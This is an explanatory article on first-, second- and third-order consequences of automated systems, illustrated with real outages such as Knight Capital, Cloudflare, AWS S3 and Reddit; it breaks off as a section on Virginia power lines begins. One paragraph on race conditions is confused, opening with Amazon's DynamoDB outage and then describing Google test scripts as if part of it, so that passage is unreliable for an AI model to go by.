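# Second- and third-order consequences in automated systems, and how designers try to anticipate them

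## What first-, second- and third-order consequences are

An automated system is machinery or software that acts without a person deciding on each action. Examples include a thermostat, a ten-line script that tidies a disk, a program that approves loans, and a software agent that runs on a large language model. Each acts on surroundings that contain other things, and the effects continue past the point its designer had in mind. Engineers and social scientists often sort such effects by order, meaning the number of causal steps between the action and the effect.

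A first-order consequence is the direct effect of an automated action, usually the one the system was built to produce. A second-order consequence is an effect of a first-order consequence, a third-order consequence is an effect of a second-order consequence, and so on. A side effect is any effect, of any order, other than the one the designer wanted. When a drill makes a hole and a noise, both are first-order consequences, but only the noise is a side effect.

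For example, an administrator might write a script that deletes old log files (the records programs keep of their own activity) whenever a company server's disk is 90% full. The first-order consequence of running the script is that the old files are gone and the disk has room again. But a billing job on the same server reads those files to work out what customers owe, so the second-order consequence is that the job fails. It then restarts and fails repeatedly, writing an error message each time. The third-order consequence is that these messages fill the disk, which triggers the script again.

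Every program here ran as its author wrote it. The administrator would probably describe the first-order consequence as "space becomes free", which gives no reason to expect a problem with billing. Billing is affected because the same event also removed the files. People tend to describe an action by its purpose, but the next consequence may follow from some other feature of it.

### How much the count can bear

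The number of steps depends a lot on who draws the chain. A much older example comes from technology assessment, the study of what a new technology may do to society. Porter's *Technology Assessment* (1995) includes a six-step chain about television, adapted from a 1971 work by Joseph Coates. People have a new source of entertainment at home (first order), so they stay in and go less to local clubs and bars (second). Neighbours meet less often and so know each other less well (third). They feel isolated and find it hard to unite over common problems (fourth). Family members then depend more on one another for their psychological needs (fifth), and spouses who cannot meet those needs grow frustrated and may divorce (sixth). Coates's companion chains for the automobile and the refrigerator also end in sixth-order divorce. Porter calls the analyses "semi-serious".

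The order of a consequence depends on how finely the chain is divided. The third step on that list contains two steps, because neighbours meet less often and so know each other less well. If these are counted separately, divorce becomes a seventh-order consequence of television. The billing failure can also be divided differently. Between the missing files and the failed job, a programmer would include the operating system returning an error, the job exiting and a scheduler starting it again. A finance director would go directly from the clean-up to the unsent invoices.

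A little probability shows why the redrawing is harmless and why the count is no measure of importance. Suppose that event A leads to event C only by way of event B. Then

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If both terms on the right are 0.8, the chance of C given A is 0.64. Leaving B out of the drawing shortens the chain from two steps to one, but it doesn't change how likely C is or how much damage it does. A long chain of doubtful links, however, is unlikely to hold as a whole. Five links separate the first-order consequence of television from the sixth, and if each held with a probability of 0.8 (an invented and perhaps generous figure), the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. Porter concludes that an assessment of this kind can only aim to reduce uncertainty about the future.

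One workable convention is to count a new step whenever the effect passes to a different component or group of people. By that rule, the log-file chain has three steps: disk, billing job, and disk again. The boundaries between steps also tend to fall where people's knowledge ends, since the person who looks after the disk often doesn't look after billing.

### Unintended, unanticipated, unforeseeable

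Some writers number consequences by intention rather than by causal distance. Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment*, a staff paper at George Washington University, treats first-order consequences as the objective of a programme and second-order effects as its "unwanted and unlooked-for by-products". The two methods often agree, but they differ in Black's own examples. A new dam harms people who use the water downstream, an effect he calls direct, obvious and easy to anticipate. This harm is first-order if we count causal steps, but second-order if we go by intention. Black also classes the welfare savings from a job-training programme as second-order because they are indirect. However, an agency might well cite those savings as a reason for running the programme, in which case they would not fit his description of second-order effects as unwanted.

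It is better to treat a consequence's distance from the original action, whether it was intended, and how long it takes to appear as separate properties. Coates's 1976 definition of the field, which appears in *Technology Assessment* from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), emphasizes consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The "or" means that a consequence need not be all three. An encyclopedia entry, *Unintended Consequences*, links the properties more closely. It says that direct effects come fairly quickly, indirect ones are likely to take longer, and secondary effects generally fall on people or places outside the target. These are reasonable as tendencies, but the link between indirectness and delay is weak in software, where a billing job can fail within a second of the deletion.

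"Unintended" has two neighbours with which people often confuse it, and reference works in sociology sometimes treat the first pair as synonyms:

- An unintended consequence is one that formed no part of anybody's aim in acting.
- An unanticipated consequence is one that the people responsible did not in fact expect.
- An unforeseeable consequence is one that they could not have expected, given the knowledge available at the time and a reasonable effort to use it.

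An unforeseeable consequence is also unanticipated, and an unanticipated consequence is also unintended, since nobody can aim at a result that has not occurred to them. The reverse does not hold. The administrator may know that deleting old logs will make old faults harder to investigate and delete them anyway, which makes that consequence unintended but anticipated. The billing failure was unanticipated but foreseeable, because an afternoon's search for programs that open those files would have revealed it. If the company installs a new program next year that needs the same files, and nobody had thought of buying it when the script was introduced, the resulting failure comes close to being unforeseeable.

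The distinction matters because each kind of effect calls for a different response. More analysis before launch can help with effects that people could have foreseen but did not. It can't help with unforeseeable effects, where the only protection is a system that does limited damage when it fails. Effects that the designer expected and accepted call only for a debate about whether the trade-off was fair to the people harmed.

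### Why people miss consequences, and how they might notice them

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how unanticipated results come about in his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He listed five causes. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on an action. The administrator, for instance, has no list of the programs that read the log files. (Black observed of technology generally that researchers have often never studied relationships that nobody thought important.) The second is error, which includes repeating what worked before in a situation where it no longer applies. Perhaps the administrator copied the script from a web server, where it had run for years and nothing read the old logs.

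Merton's third cause is an immediate interest so strong that people ignore later effects. When a disk alarm sounds at three in the morning, an engineer may switch on the script to stop it and put off checking who uses the files. Basic values can have the same effect when people act on a principle without considering the results. To respect privacy, a company may program its system to delete all customer data after thirty days, and then be unable to correct a wrong bill from two months ago. Merton added that such results may eventually change the values themselves. His last cause is the self-defeating prediction, which changes the behavior it predicts. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be empty and sends drivers down it, the road fills.

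Merton confined his argument to purposive action, meaning conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. A script has no motives, so his causes apply to the people who write, install and configure it. With automation, an administrator chooses once, and the script keeps carrying out that choice even after the server's contents have changed. A person deleting files by hand might have noticed a folder with "billing" in its name. Merton declined to make any general claim about whether social planning can work.

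*Second-Order Consequences* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, came out of a project on how space exploration might affect American life, which NASA supported with a grant in 1962. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society*, the researchers looked for ways to anticipate, detect, measure and evaluate secondary effects. An earlier volume from the project used the railroad as a historical analogy for the space programme. Another developed social indicators, which are statistics that record "how good" rather than "how much".

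For automation, the useful part is the distinction between detecting an effect and anticipating it. People can catch an unpredicted effect early if they measure the right thing, but designers naturally measure the first-order effect, because they built the system to produce it. In the invented server example, the disk gauge drops below 90% and the script appears to have worked, but a daily count of invoices sent would have shown the problem.

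### Accidents that arise from interactions

Some systems produce surprises of this kind far more readily than others. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, offered an explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which drew on his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He identified two conditions, complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, or that operators cannot readily see or understand. On a simple assembly line, by contrast, operators can easily see that a stoppage at one station leaves the next without work. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack to stop an effect from passing from one part to another.

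In Perrow's account, complex interactions allow two or more failures to combine in a way that nobody expected, and tight coupling lets the combination spread before anyone has understood it. He called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that a system with both properties is likely to have such an accident over enough years or decades, even if everyone in it tries hard to be safe. It does not mean that these accidents are frequent. He held that complex systems are bound to contain multiple faults that planning cannot avoid, a claim that researchers in hazard analysis dispute. He also observed that safety devices sometimes help to cause the accident because they add parts and connections of their own. The log script is a small example of such a device, since its only purpose is to protect the disk.

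The server meets the condition of complex interaction because two programs with no declared connection affect each other through shared files and a shared disk. The same chain of consequences can be tightly or loosely coupled, depending on how quickly the freed disk space fills. Suppose the script frees 100 gigabytes and each failure of the billing job writes one megabyte of error messages. The messages will fill the space in a little over a day if the job retries every second, but will take more than eleven years if it retries once an hour.

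A latent defect is a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur together. The billing job's undeclared dependence on old log files could remain harmless for years as long as the disk stayed below 90%. The board that reviewed the Apollo 13 accident of 1970 described a more serious example. Before the flight, heaters in an oxygen tank ran for an unusually long time. Thermostatic switches, a very simple form of automation, might have been expected to protect the tank but did not. Many of the officials who reviewed the procedure did not know about the extended heating, none recognised that it could have caused damage, and the tank was used on the mission.

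The trigger is the event that starts a failure, as distinct from what spreads the failure or keeps it going. On the server, the trigger is the disk reaching 90%, which the script's author had expected and provided for. An investigator who asked only what triggered the failure would therefore find the least informative part of the explanation.

A feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens it, keeps the failure going. The administrator deliberately built a weakening loop, in which a fuller disk triggers deletion and deletion makes the disk less full. The billing job adds a strengthening loop, in which deletion causes errors and the error messages fill the disk. Because the script removes only old files and the error messages are new, it finds little to delete on its second run, and the disk keeps filling. Engineers call a failure metastable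 when the system's own behaviour sustains it after its trigger has gone.

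## Why simple scripts fail in surprising ways

A short program can be easy to read but hard to predict, because what it does depends partly on the state of everything it touches when it runs. That includes which files exist, who may open them and what other programs are doing. *Caruca* (2025), a paper on working out what Unix commands do, points out that `rm`, the standard command for deleting a file, succeeds when followed by a name only if that name belongs to an ordinary file. If the name belongs to a folder or to nothing at all, the same command fails, and a reader cannot tell from the line alone which will happen.

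The number of situations a script can face doubles with each independent true-or-false condition that affects its result. These conditions might include whether the disk is nearly full, whether the billing job is running, and whether the log folder still has its old name. Twenty such conditions produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a tester who tried one per second would need twelve days to get through them. With thirty conditions, it would take 34 years.

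Testing is less hopeless than this arithmetic suggests. If a failure needs only three of the twenty conditions to take particular values, it occurs in one combination out of eight, and a tester who picked combinations at random would probably find it within a few tries. But testers usually run the script on a test machine where conditions are much the same every time, so a thousand successful runs may cover only one combination.

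### An unstated assumption stops being true

In January 2015, Linux users of Steam, a shop and launcher for video games, reported that its start-up script could delete their personal files. The script contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which deletes everything inside the folder named in the variable STEAMROOT. The programmer had assumed that the variable would always contain a name. When it was empty, the command started at "/", the top of the whole file system, and deleted whatever the user had permission to delete. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that the affected users appeared to have moved their Steam folder or run the script with a reset option. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) reports that the script never checked the variable, although someone had apparently seen the danger, because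 a comment on the line read "Scary!"

An assumption can also be sensible for nearly every machine and wrong for a few. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a cluster of machines that ran Bigtable, the company's large-scale data store. Engineers had left the first of each machine's twelve disks unused, which reduced delays. A year later, new automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. It erased all the Bigtable data in that cluster at once. Google had live copies elsewhere, so the loss was temporary.

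Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many other websites, had a much more public failure of this type on 18 November 2025. In its post-mortem (an engineering account of a failure), Cloudflare (2025) traces the problem to a database query. One of the company's products uses a model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a "feature file", a list of traits to consider. The query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and the new version quickly goes out to every machine in the network.

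The query listed a table's columns. It specified the table but not the database, which worked as long as the account could see the table in only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began introducing new permissions intended to make queries more secure and reliable. The change also let users see a second database with tables of the same name, so the query returned duplicate columns and the feature file grew.

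The software on the receiving machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, which had seemed generous because the model normally used about 60. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would not have exceeded the limit, so the number of features must have more than tripled.) When the count passed 200, the software produced an error that no other code handled, and it crashed. Visitors to customers' sites started seeing error pages at about 11:20. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

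Machines running an older version of the software didn't crash, but they gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have turned away many human visitors. The crash also disabled Turnstile, the check that Cloudflare uses on its own login page, so most customers couldn't log in to change their settings. The problem had started in a database and passed through a file generator, the traffic software and a login check before it reached these customers.

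Cloudflare's gradual rollout of the permissions made the cause harder to find. Only some database machines had the new permissions at first, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. Engineers normally introduce changes gradually as a precaution, but here only the permissions spread gradually, while the resulting file went to the whole network within minutes.

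### A check is out of date when the action runs

Many scripts check something and then act on the result, which may no longer be true by then. Suppose the administrator's script lists old log files at 3:00 and deletes them one by one until 3:10. At 3:05 an accountant saves a corrected billing record over one of the listed files. At 3:07 the script deletes that file, although it is now two minutes old.

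This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which separate activities reach a shared resource. *Raising Security Awareness using Cybersecurity Challenges in Embedded Programming Courses* (2021) says that a race can occur when two or more processes use a resource at the same time and at least one of them tries to change it. When a program checks something that then changes before the program relies on the result, programmers call the fault "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the classic Unix case, in which a privileged program checks the file behind a name, an attacker swaps in a different file, and the program then opens that file.

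A race condition between Amazon's own automated processes, with no attacker involved, set off the outage of its DynamoDB database in October 2025. Google engineers wrote tests to find wrong settings in new clusters and paired each test with a script that corrected the setting. Because time passed between the test, the correction and the retest, some tests passed on one run and failed on the next. Some corrections were also unsafe to apply twice, so a false alarm could leave a cluster in an inconsistent state. Google later judged the approach "deeply flawed".

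In December 2021, an update to a running backup script caused the loss of research files at Kyoto University. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the university's supercomputer, used the script to delete log files more than ten days old. According to HPE's letter of apology, quoted in The Stack, staff had renamed a variable to make the script more readable, then installed the new version over the old one during a run. The Unix shell reads a script piece by piece, so the run began with the old text and continued with the new text, which used a variable name that no earlier line had set. That variable should have held the name of the log folder. Without it, the delete command ran on the research files, though it still deleted only old ones. It ran for about 43 hours. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) puts the loss at about 77 terabytes in 34 million files, belonging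 to 14 research groups. Backups could not restore the files of four of the groups.

Races are hard to test for because most runs don't trigger them. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied a security flaw in runc, a program that starts containers (compartments that keep pieces of software apart). The gap between check and use typically lasted no more than 28 millionths of a second, and their deliberate attacks succeeded in only 603 of 2,000 runs. At that rate, a programmer who tests a useless repair against the attack three times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing every attack fail and concluding that the repair works. When they paused the program at the critical moment, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs.

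The best-known remedy is to combine the check and the action in a single operation, so that nothing can come between them. Operating systems offer such operations for some common tasks. For other tasks, a programmer can shorten the gap. If the administrator's script checked each file's age again just before deleting it, the accountant's record would almost certainly survive, although a file could still change in the brief moment between the second check and the deletion.

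### Old code runs again

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The main source is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

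Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the market to fill them. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop sending child orders once a parent order was complete, but this defect did no harm for seven years.

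In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused that function's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function the router runs. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

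On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) gives the same duration. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

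These trades also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew. Going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad release, but it assumes that the old version can safely handle the orders now arriving, which Knight's could not.

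Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That seems fair, but a double-check would have had to work every time Knight changed the router, whereas deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have removed the danger permanently.

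Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Faulty input passes as valid

Programs often check that an input has the right form, for example that a price is a number, but an input can pass this check and still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used averaged income in place of what people had actually earned each fortnight. Knight had a similar problem in October 2011, when it used invented data for a weekend test and one of its trading desks kept using them to quote prices on Monday morning. The SEC puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

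The faulty input may also be a request from one program to another. Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own internet addresses to its network, in blocks called prefixes. In February 2026 the company introduced an automatic task to delete prefixes that were due for removal. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) shows the code that failed. The task asked a server for a list of prefixes and included the marker `pending_delete`, but gave it no value. Because the value was empty, the server's code handled the request as though the marker were absent. It returned every prefix, and the task started to delete them all.

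According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), the server expected something like `pending_delete=true`, so the fault was a few missing characters. An engineer stopped the task 50 minutes later, but by then about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of all those customers had brought, had disappeared from Cloudflare's network. Many services that used them became unreachable.

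Each program makes some sense on its own. An empty filter often means "no filter", and returning the full list is reasonable when a person is browsing but dangerous when a program deletes whatever is on the list. Cloudflare's engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but they had not tested the task running without a customer's instruction, and their test data were not realistic enough to expose the fault. The task was part of an effort to make the company's systems more resilient by replacing risky manual work.

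*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a similar jump in scope at Google. An engineer submitted a request to erase one rack of machines in the content delivery network, but a query bug sent every machine in that network for erasure. Users' queries slowed down, the internal network became congested, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand.

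### How speed enlarges a small error

A rough formula helps to explain why some of these mistakes became so large:

damage = rate of action × time until somebody stops it,

up to the total that there is to lose. Cloudflare's clean-up task removed about 22 prefixes a minute for 50 minutes, which gives the 1,100. At that rate it would have needed over three hours to remove all 4,306, so people had time to save most of them. Knight's router was much faster. Even if staff had stopped it after one minute, it would already have made nearly 90,000 trades.

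When a command takes effect almost immediately, even a quick reaction comes too late. On 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were investigating a slow billing process in S3, a storage service on which many websites and other Amazon services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time a team member following an established procedure entered a command to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended.

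A person disconnecting servers one at a time might have noticed trouble after the first few, but the command had already removed servers that supported two other parts of S3. One was the index, which records the location of every stored object and which S3 needs to read, list, save or delete anything. The other assigned space to new objects and could not work properly without the index.

The formula understates the harm here because the damage was not proportional to the number of servers removed. AWS had built S3 to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers. But past a certain point, both parts needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests in that region until they were running again. AWS had not fully restarted either part in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected.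 S3 returned to normal operation at 1:54 p.m., over four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the tool for this depended on S3.

AWS accepted that staff would sometimes enter the wrong input, so it changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity.

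### How far simplicity helps

An engineer could reasonably take these cases as an argument for simpler systems. Google notes in its guidance on distributed systems that people's error rate roughly rises with the complexity of the task. Simpler scripts are also easier to test. If a script's result depends on ten conditions instead of twenty, the number of combinations falls from over a million to 1,024, and testing all of them becomes realistic.

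A program's length is a poor guide to how many conditions it depends on. The line that emptied Steam users' folders was very short, and making it safe would have required more code to stop the script if the variable was empty. AWS also made its tool safer by adding to it. Short scripts are not especially reliable in practice. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) mentions that one research tool found numerous bugs in the maintainer scripts of Debian, a version of Linux. These scripts mostly do small jobs when a user installs or removes a package.

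Short code does prevent some failures. It has fewer branches for a programmer to forget, and a reviewer can read all of it. Removing unused functions prevents accidents like Knight's. Automatic checkers can also find certain dangerous commands in a script. *Caruca* describes ShellCheck, which can warn about commands with the wrong arguments or a delete command aimed at a system folder, and Shseer, which goes further by analyzing how each command changes the files.

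But even a short script can fail because of something outside it. The faulty request in Cloudflare's clean-up task fits on one line, and a reviewer could not have found the fault by reading that line alone, because it appears only when the line is compared with the server's code. The query behind the November outage was just as short, and it was harmless until other engineers changed the permissions. Shortening a script also can't remove a race between it and someone else's process.

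Checks on incoming data can protect against some of these outside changes if the program also responds sensibly when a check fails. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features was meant to prevent runaway memory use, and it correctly detected the bad file, but the software then crashed. If the software had kept the previous feature file instead, the bot scores would probably have been slightly out of date and the websites would have stayed up. Cloudflare's engineers eventually ended the main outage in much the same way, by restoring an earlier version of the file.

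## Automated rules that interact

Most of the failures described so far involved an identifiable mistake, such as an unchecked variable or a server that a technician missed. Automatic functions can also cause trouble when each one meets its specification. Engineers use the term "feature interaction" for behaviour that appears only when two separately correct functions run together.

### Two phone features that share a signal

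The problem first became notorious in telephony. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, explains that computer-controlled switches, which arrived in the 1960s, made it possible for phone companies to add optional features, such as call forwarding, to the basic service. Interactions are especially common in telephony because every feature modifies the same thing, a live conversation between people.

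*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) describes a conflict between Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling. A telephone can send only a few signals to the network, and both features use the "flash", a brief press on the switch that normally ends a call. With Three-Way Calling, a customer talking to Greg flashes to put him on hold, dials John, and flashes again to join all three in one call. With Call Waiting, she hears a tone if John rings while she is talking to Greg. She flashes to put Greg on hold and answer John, and each later flash switches between the two.

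Suppose she has both features and is talking to John while Greg waits. A flash could mean "go back to Greg" or "put us all together". Each feature has a clear rule for the flash, but the rules conflict. The network usually avoided the ambiguity by turning one feature off while the other was active, and customers had to learn when this happened.

Extra buttons would solve that conflict but not all the others. In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. In another, an automatic conference service calls Alice, and her Find Me feature plays a recording asking the caller to wait while the feature locates her. The conference service treats the recording as a person answering, asks for a PIN, and disconnects before Alice can pick up.

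Sometimes the correct behaviour depends on facts the network doesn't have. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk today, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary, not Alice's. The settings are identical in both cases. Zave also insists that some interactions are good, such as when a customer's personal directory replaces an incoming number with a friend's name.

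### Why testing pairs is not enough

A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Griffeth examined eight common phone features, which make 28 pairs, and found 37 documented interactions across 20 of them. That proportion is probably unusually high, because phone features have so much in common. But the number of pairs grows quickly in any system. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and adding one more feature creates another 20 to check.

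Even a tester who covers every pair can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small set of tests for a program that must run on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two versions of the internet protocol:

| Test | Protocol | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IPv4 | Intel | Windows |
| 2 | IPv4 | AMD | Linux |
| 3 | IPv6 | Intel | Linux |
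| 4 | IPv6 | AMD | Windows |

These four tests include every possible pair of values, but only four of the eight full combinations. Linux runs with AMD in test 2, Linux with IPv6 in test 3, and AMD with IPv6 in test 4. No test combines all three, so a fault that needs all three would go unnoticed.

Covering larger groups takes far more work. Twenty features make 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) notes that some configurable software has thousands of options, and that methods which list every interaction will not scale to the largest systems for groups bigger than pairs. A thousand options make about 500,000 pairs but 166 million groups of three.

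Records of real failures are more encouraging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Kuhn and colleagues had not yet found a fault that needed seven. According to LogiGear Magazine, estimates of how many faults pair testing can find range from 50 to 97 percent. The magazine also describes a medical device error that occurred only when four values coincided, including an elapsed time of exactly 31 days.

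These findings support testing groups of four to six factors when a tester can list the factors. Testing is harder when different people installed the programs for different reasons, because nobody has a complete list of the factors.

### A tool that restarted another tool

On 11 August 2016 the discussion site Reddit was unavailable for about 90 minutes and ran poorly for about 90 more, according to Educative's *Outage Amplification*. This happened because the company's automation conflicted with changes that engineers were making by hand. Williams gives an engineer's account in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

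Reddit used an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. The autoscaler determined which servers were healthy by checking a register in which each server listed itself. To move this register to new machines, the engineers planned to stop the autoscaler, switch the servers to the new register one by one, then switch the autoscaler and restart it. The autoscaler had to stay off during the move because the old register would no longer list the servers that had switched.

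About a third of the way through, a third of Reddit's servers suddenly shut down. Puppet, a tool that keeps machines in a specified configuration, had run on its half-hourly schedule and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler read the old register, classed the servers missing from it as unhealthy and terminated them.

Puppet routinely restarts stopped programs, and the engineers had not changed its instructions to show that this stop was deliberate. Because Puppet ran every half hour, a ten-minute job started at a random moment would have had about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a run, and a job of thirty minutes or more would have been certain to coincide with one.

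The autoscaler soon replaced the missing servers, but some of those servers had held a cache, a store of frequently used data that reduces repeat requests to the databases. The new cache servers started empty, so requests went straight to the databases and overloaded them. If the running autoscaler was the first-order consequence of Puppet's action, the loss of the servers was second-order and the overloaded databases were third-order.

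Williams says that Reddit's next autoscaler would not act on many servers at once. This seems better protection than a rule about Puppet, because it works whatever causes the mistaken order. He also mentions a much simpler precaution. If the engineers had put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, Puppet could have restarted it harmlessly.

### Rules that meet in a room

Home automation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many systems let people write "if this, then that" rules, in which a trigger, such as a time or a sensor reading, starts an action. A family may add a dozen rules over several years and never read them together.

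One rule can set off another through a shared device. Suppose a woman always turns on the hall light when she comes home, so she writes a rule that switches off the burglar alarm whenever that light comes on. Before a holiday, she adds a rule that turns on the hall light at sunset to make the house look occupied. Each rule is reasonable by itself, although the first is a little careless. Together, they switch off the alarm every evening while she is away. Software could find this connection fairly easily because the hall light appears in both rules.

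The connection is harder to find when it runs through the room itself. Imagine three rules in a house where nobody is home on a winter afternoon:

- At 4 p.m., turn on the heater.
- If the room is warmer than 25°C, open the window.
- If a window opens while nobody is home, sound the siren.

The heater warms the room, which causes the window to open, which sets off the siren. The heater rule refers to neither temperature nor windows, so a search for names the rules share would miss its part in the chain. A checker would need the fact that heaters warm air and a rough estimate of how much this heater warms this room. The same rules might be harmless in a neighbour's larger living room, so it is risky to copy rules that other people have published.

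Testing the rules in pairs would also miss this case, because the siren sounds only when all three are active. In cold weather, the heater and window rules together only waste energy. The heater and siren rules don't affect each other. With only the window and siren rules, the room never gets warm enough for the window to open.

Rules can also conflict without triggering each other. If one rule turns off all the lights when the last person leaves and another turns on the porch light at the same moment, the two create a race condition, and the porch light may end up on some days and off on others.

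A longer chain can form a feedback loop. If the open window cools the room until another rule turns the heater back on, the house will alternate between heating and cooling for as long as the rules stay active. The temperature stays within limits because each rule reverses the other's effect, but two rules that push in the same direction have no such limit.

### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

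In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The cheaper of the two available cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules that set them.

Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

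0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of about 26.8 percent. After n rounds, a starting price of $100 becomes $100 × 1.2684ⁿ. The price passes $1,000 in the tenth round and $1 million in the thirty-ninth. The recorded peak was $23,698,655.93, and the number of rounds needed to reach it is

n = ln(236,986.56) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52.

At one round a day, that takes a little over seven weeks. Eisen saw only the end of the climb, because the prices were already about ten rounds below the peak when his colleague found them.

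Neither rule causes trouble when the other seller's price stays fixed. If bordeebook had held its price at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and stopped there. When both rules are active, the outcome depends on the product of the two multipliers. Prices rise without limit if the product is greater than one and fall towards zero if it is less than one. A seller that checked only its own multiplier could not have known which would happen.

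Eisen guessed that profnath owned the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He suspected that bordeebook did not own a copy and relied on its better reputation to attract buyers. It would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, which would explain why it added a margin of 27 percent.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed the high price, but bordeebook's rule was clearly still running. If profnath's old rule had resumed too, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 rounds. Either seller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price.

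The episode caused no known harm, partly because the programs repriced only once a day, which gave a biologist time to work out both formulas. If they had repriced once a second, the price would have risen from $100 to its peak in under a minute.

### Power lines and data centres in Virginia

The bookseller programs at least responded to public prices. On 10 July 2024, two sets of automatic equipment in Virginia interacted, and neither set's owners had allowed for what the other would do. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, analysed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review does not name the state, but PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the area that the utility Dominion serves.

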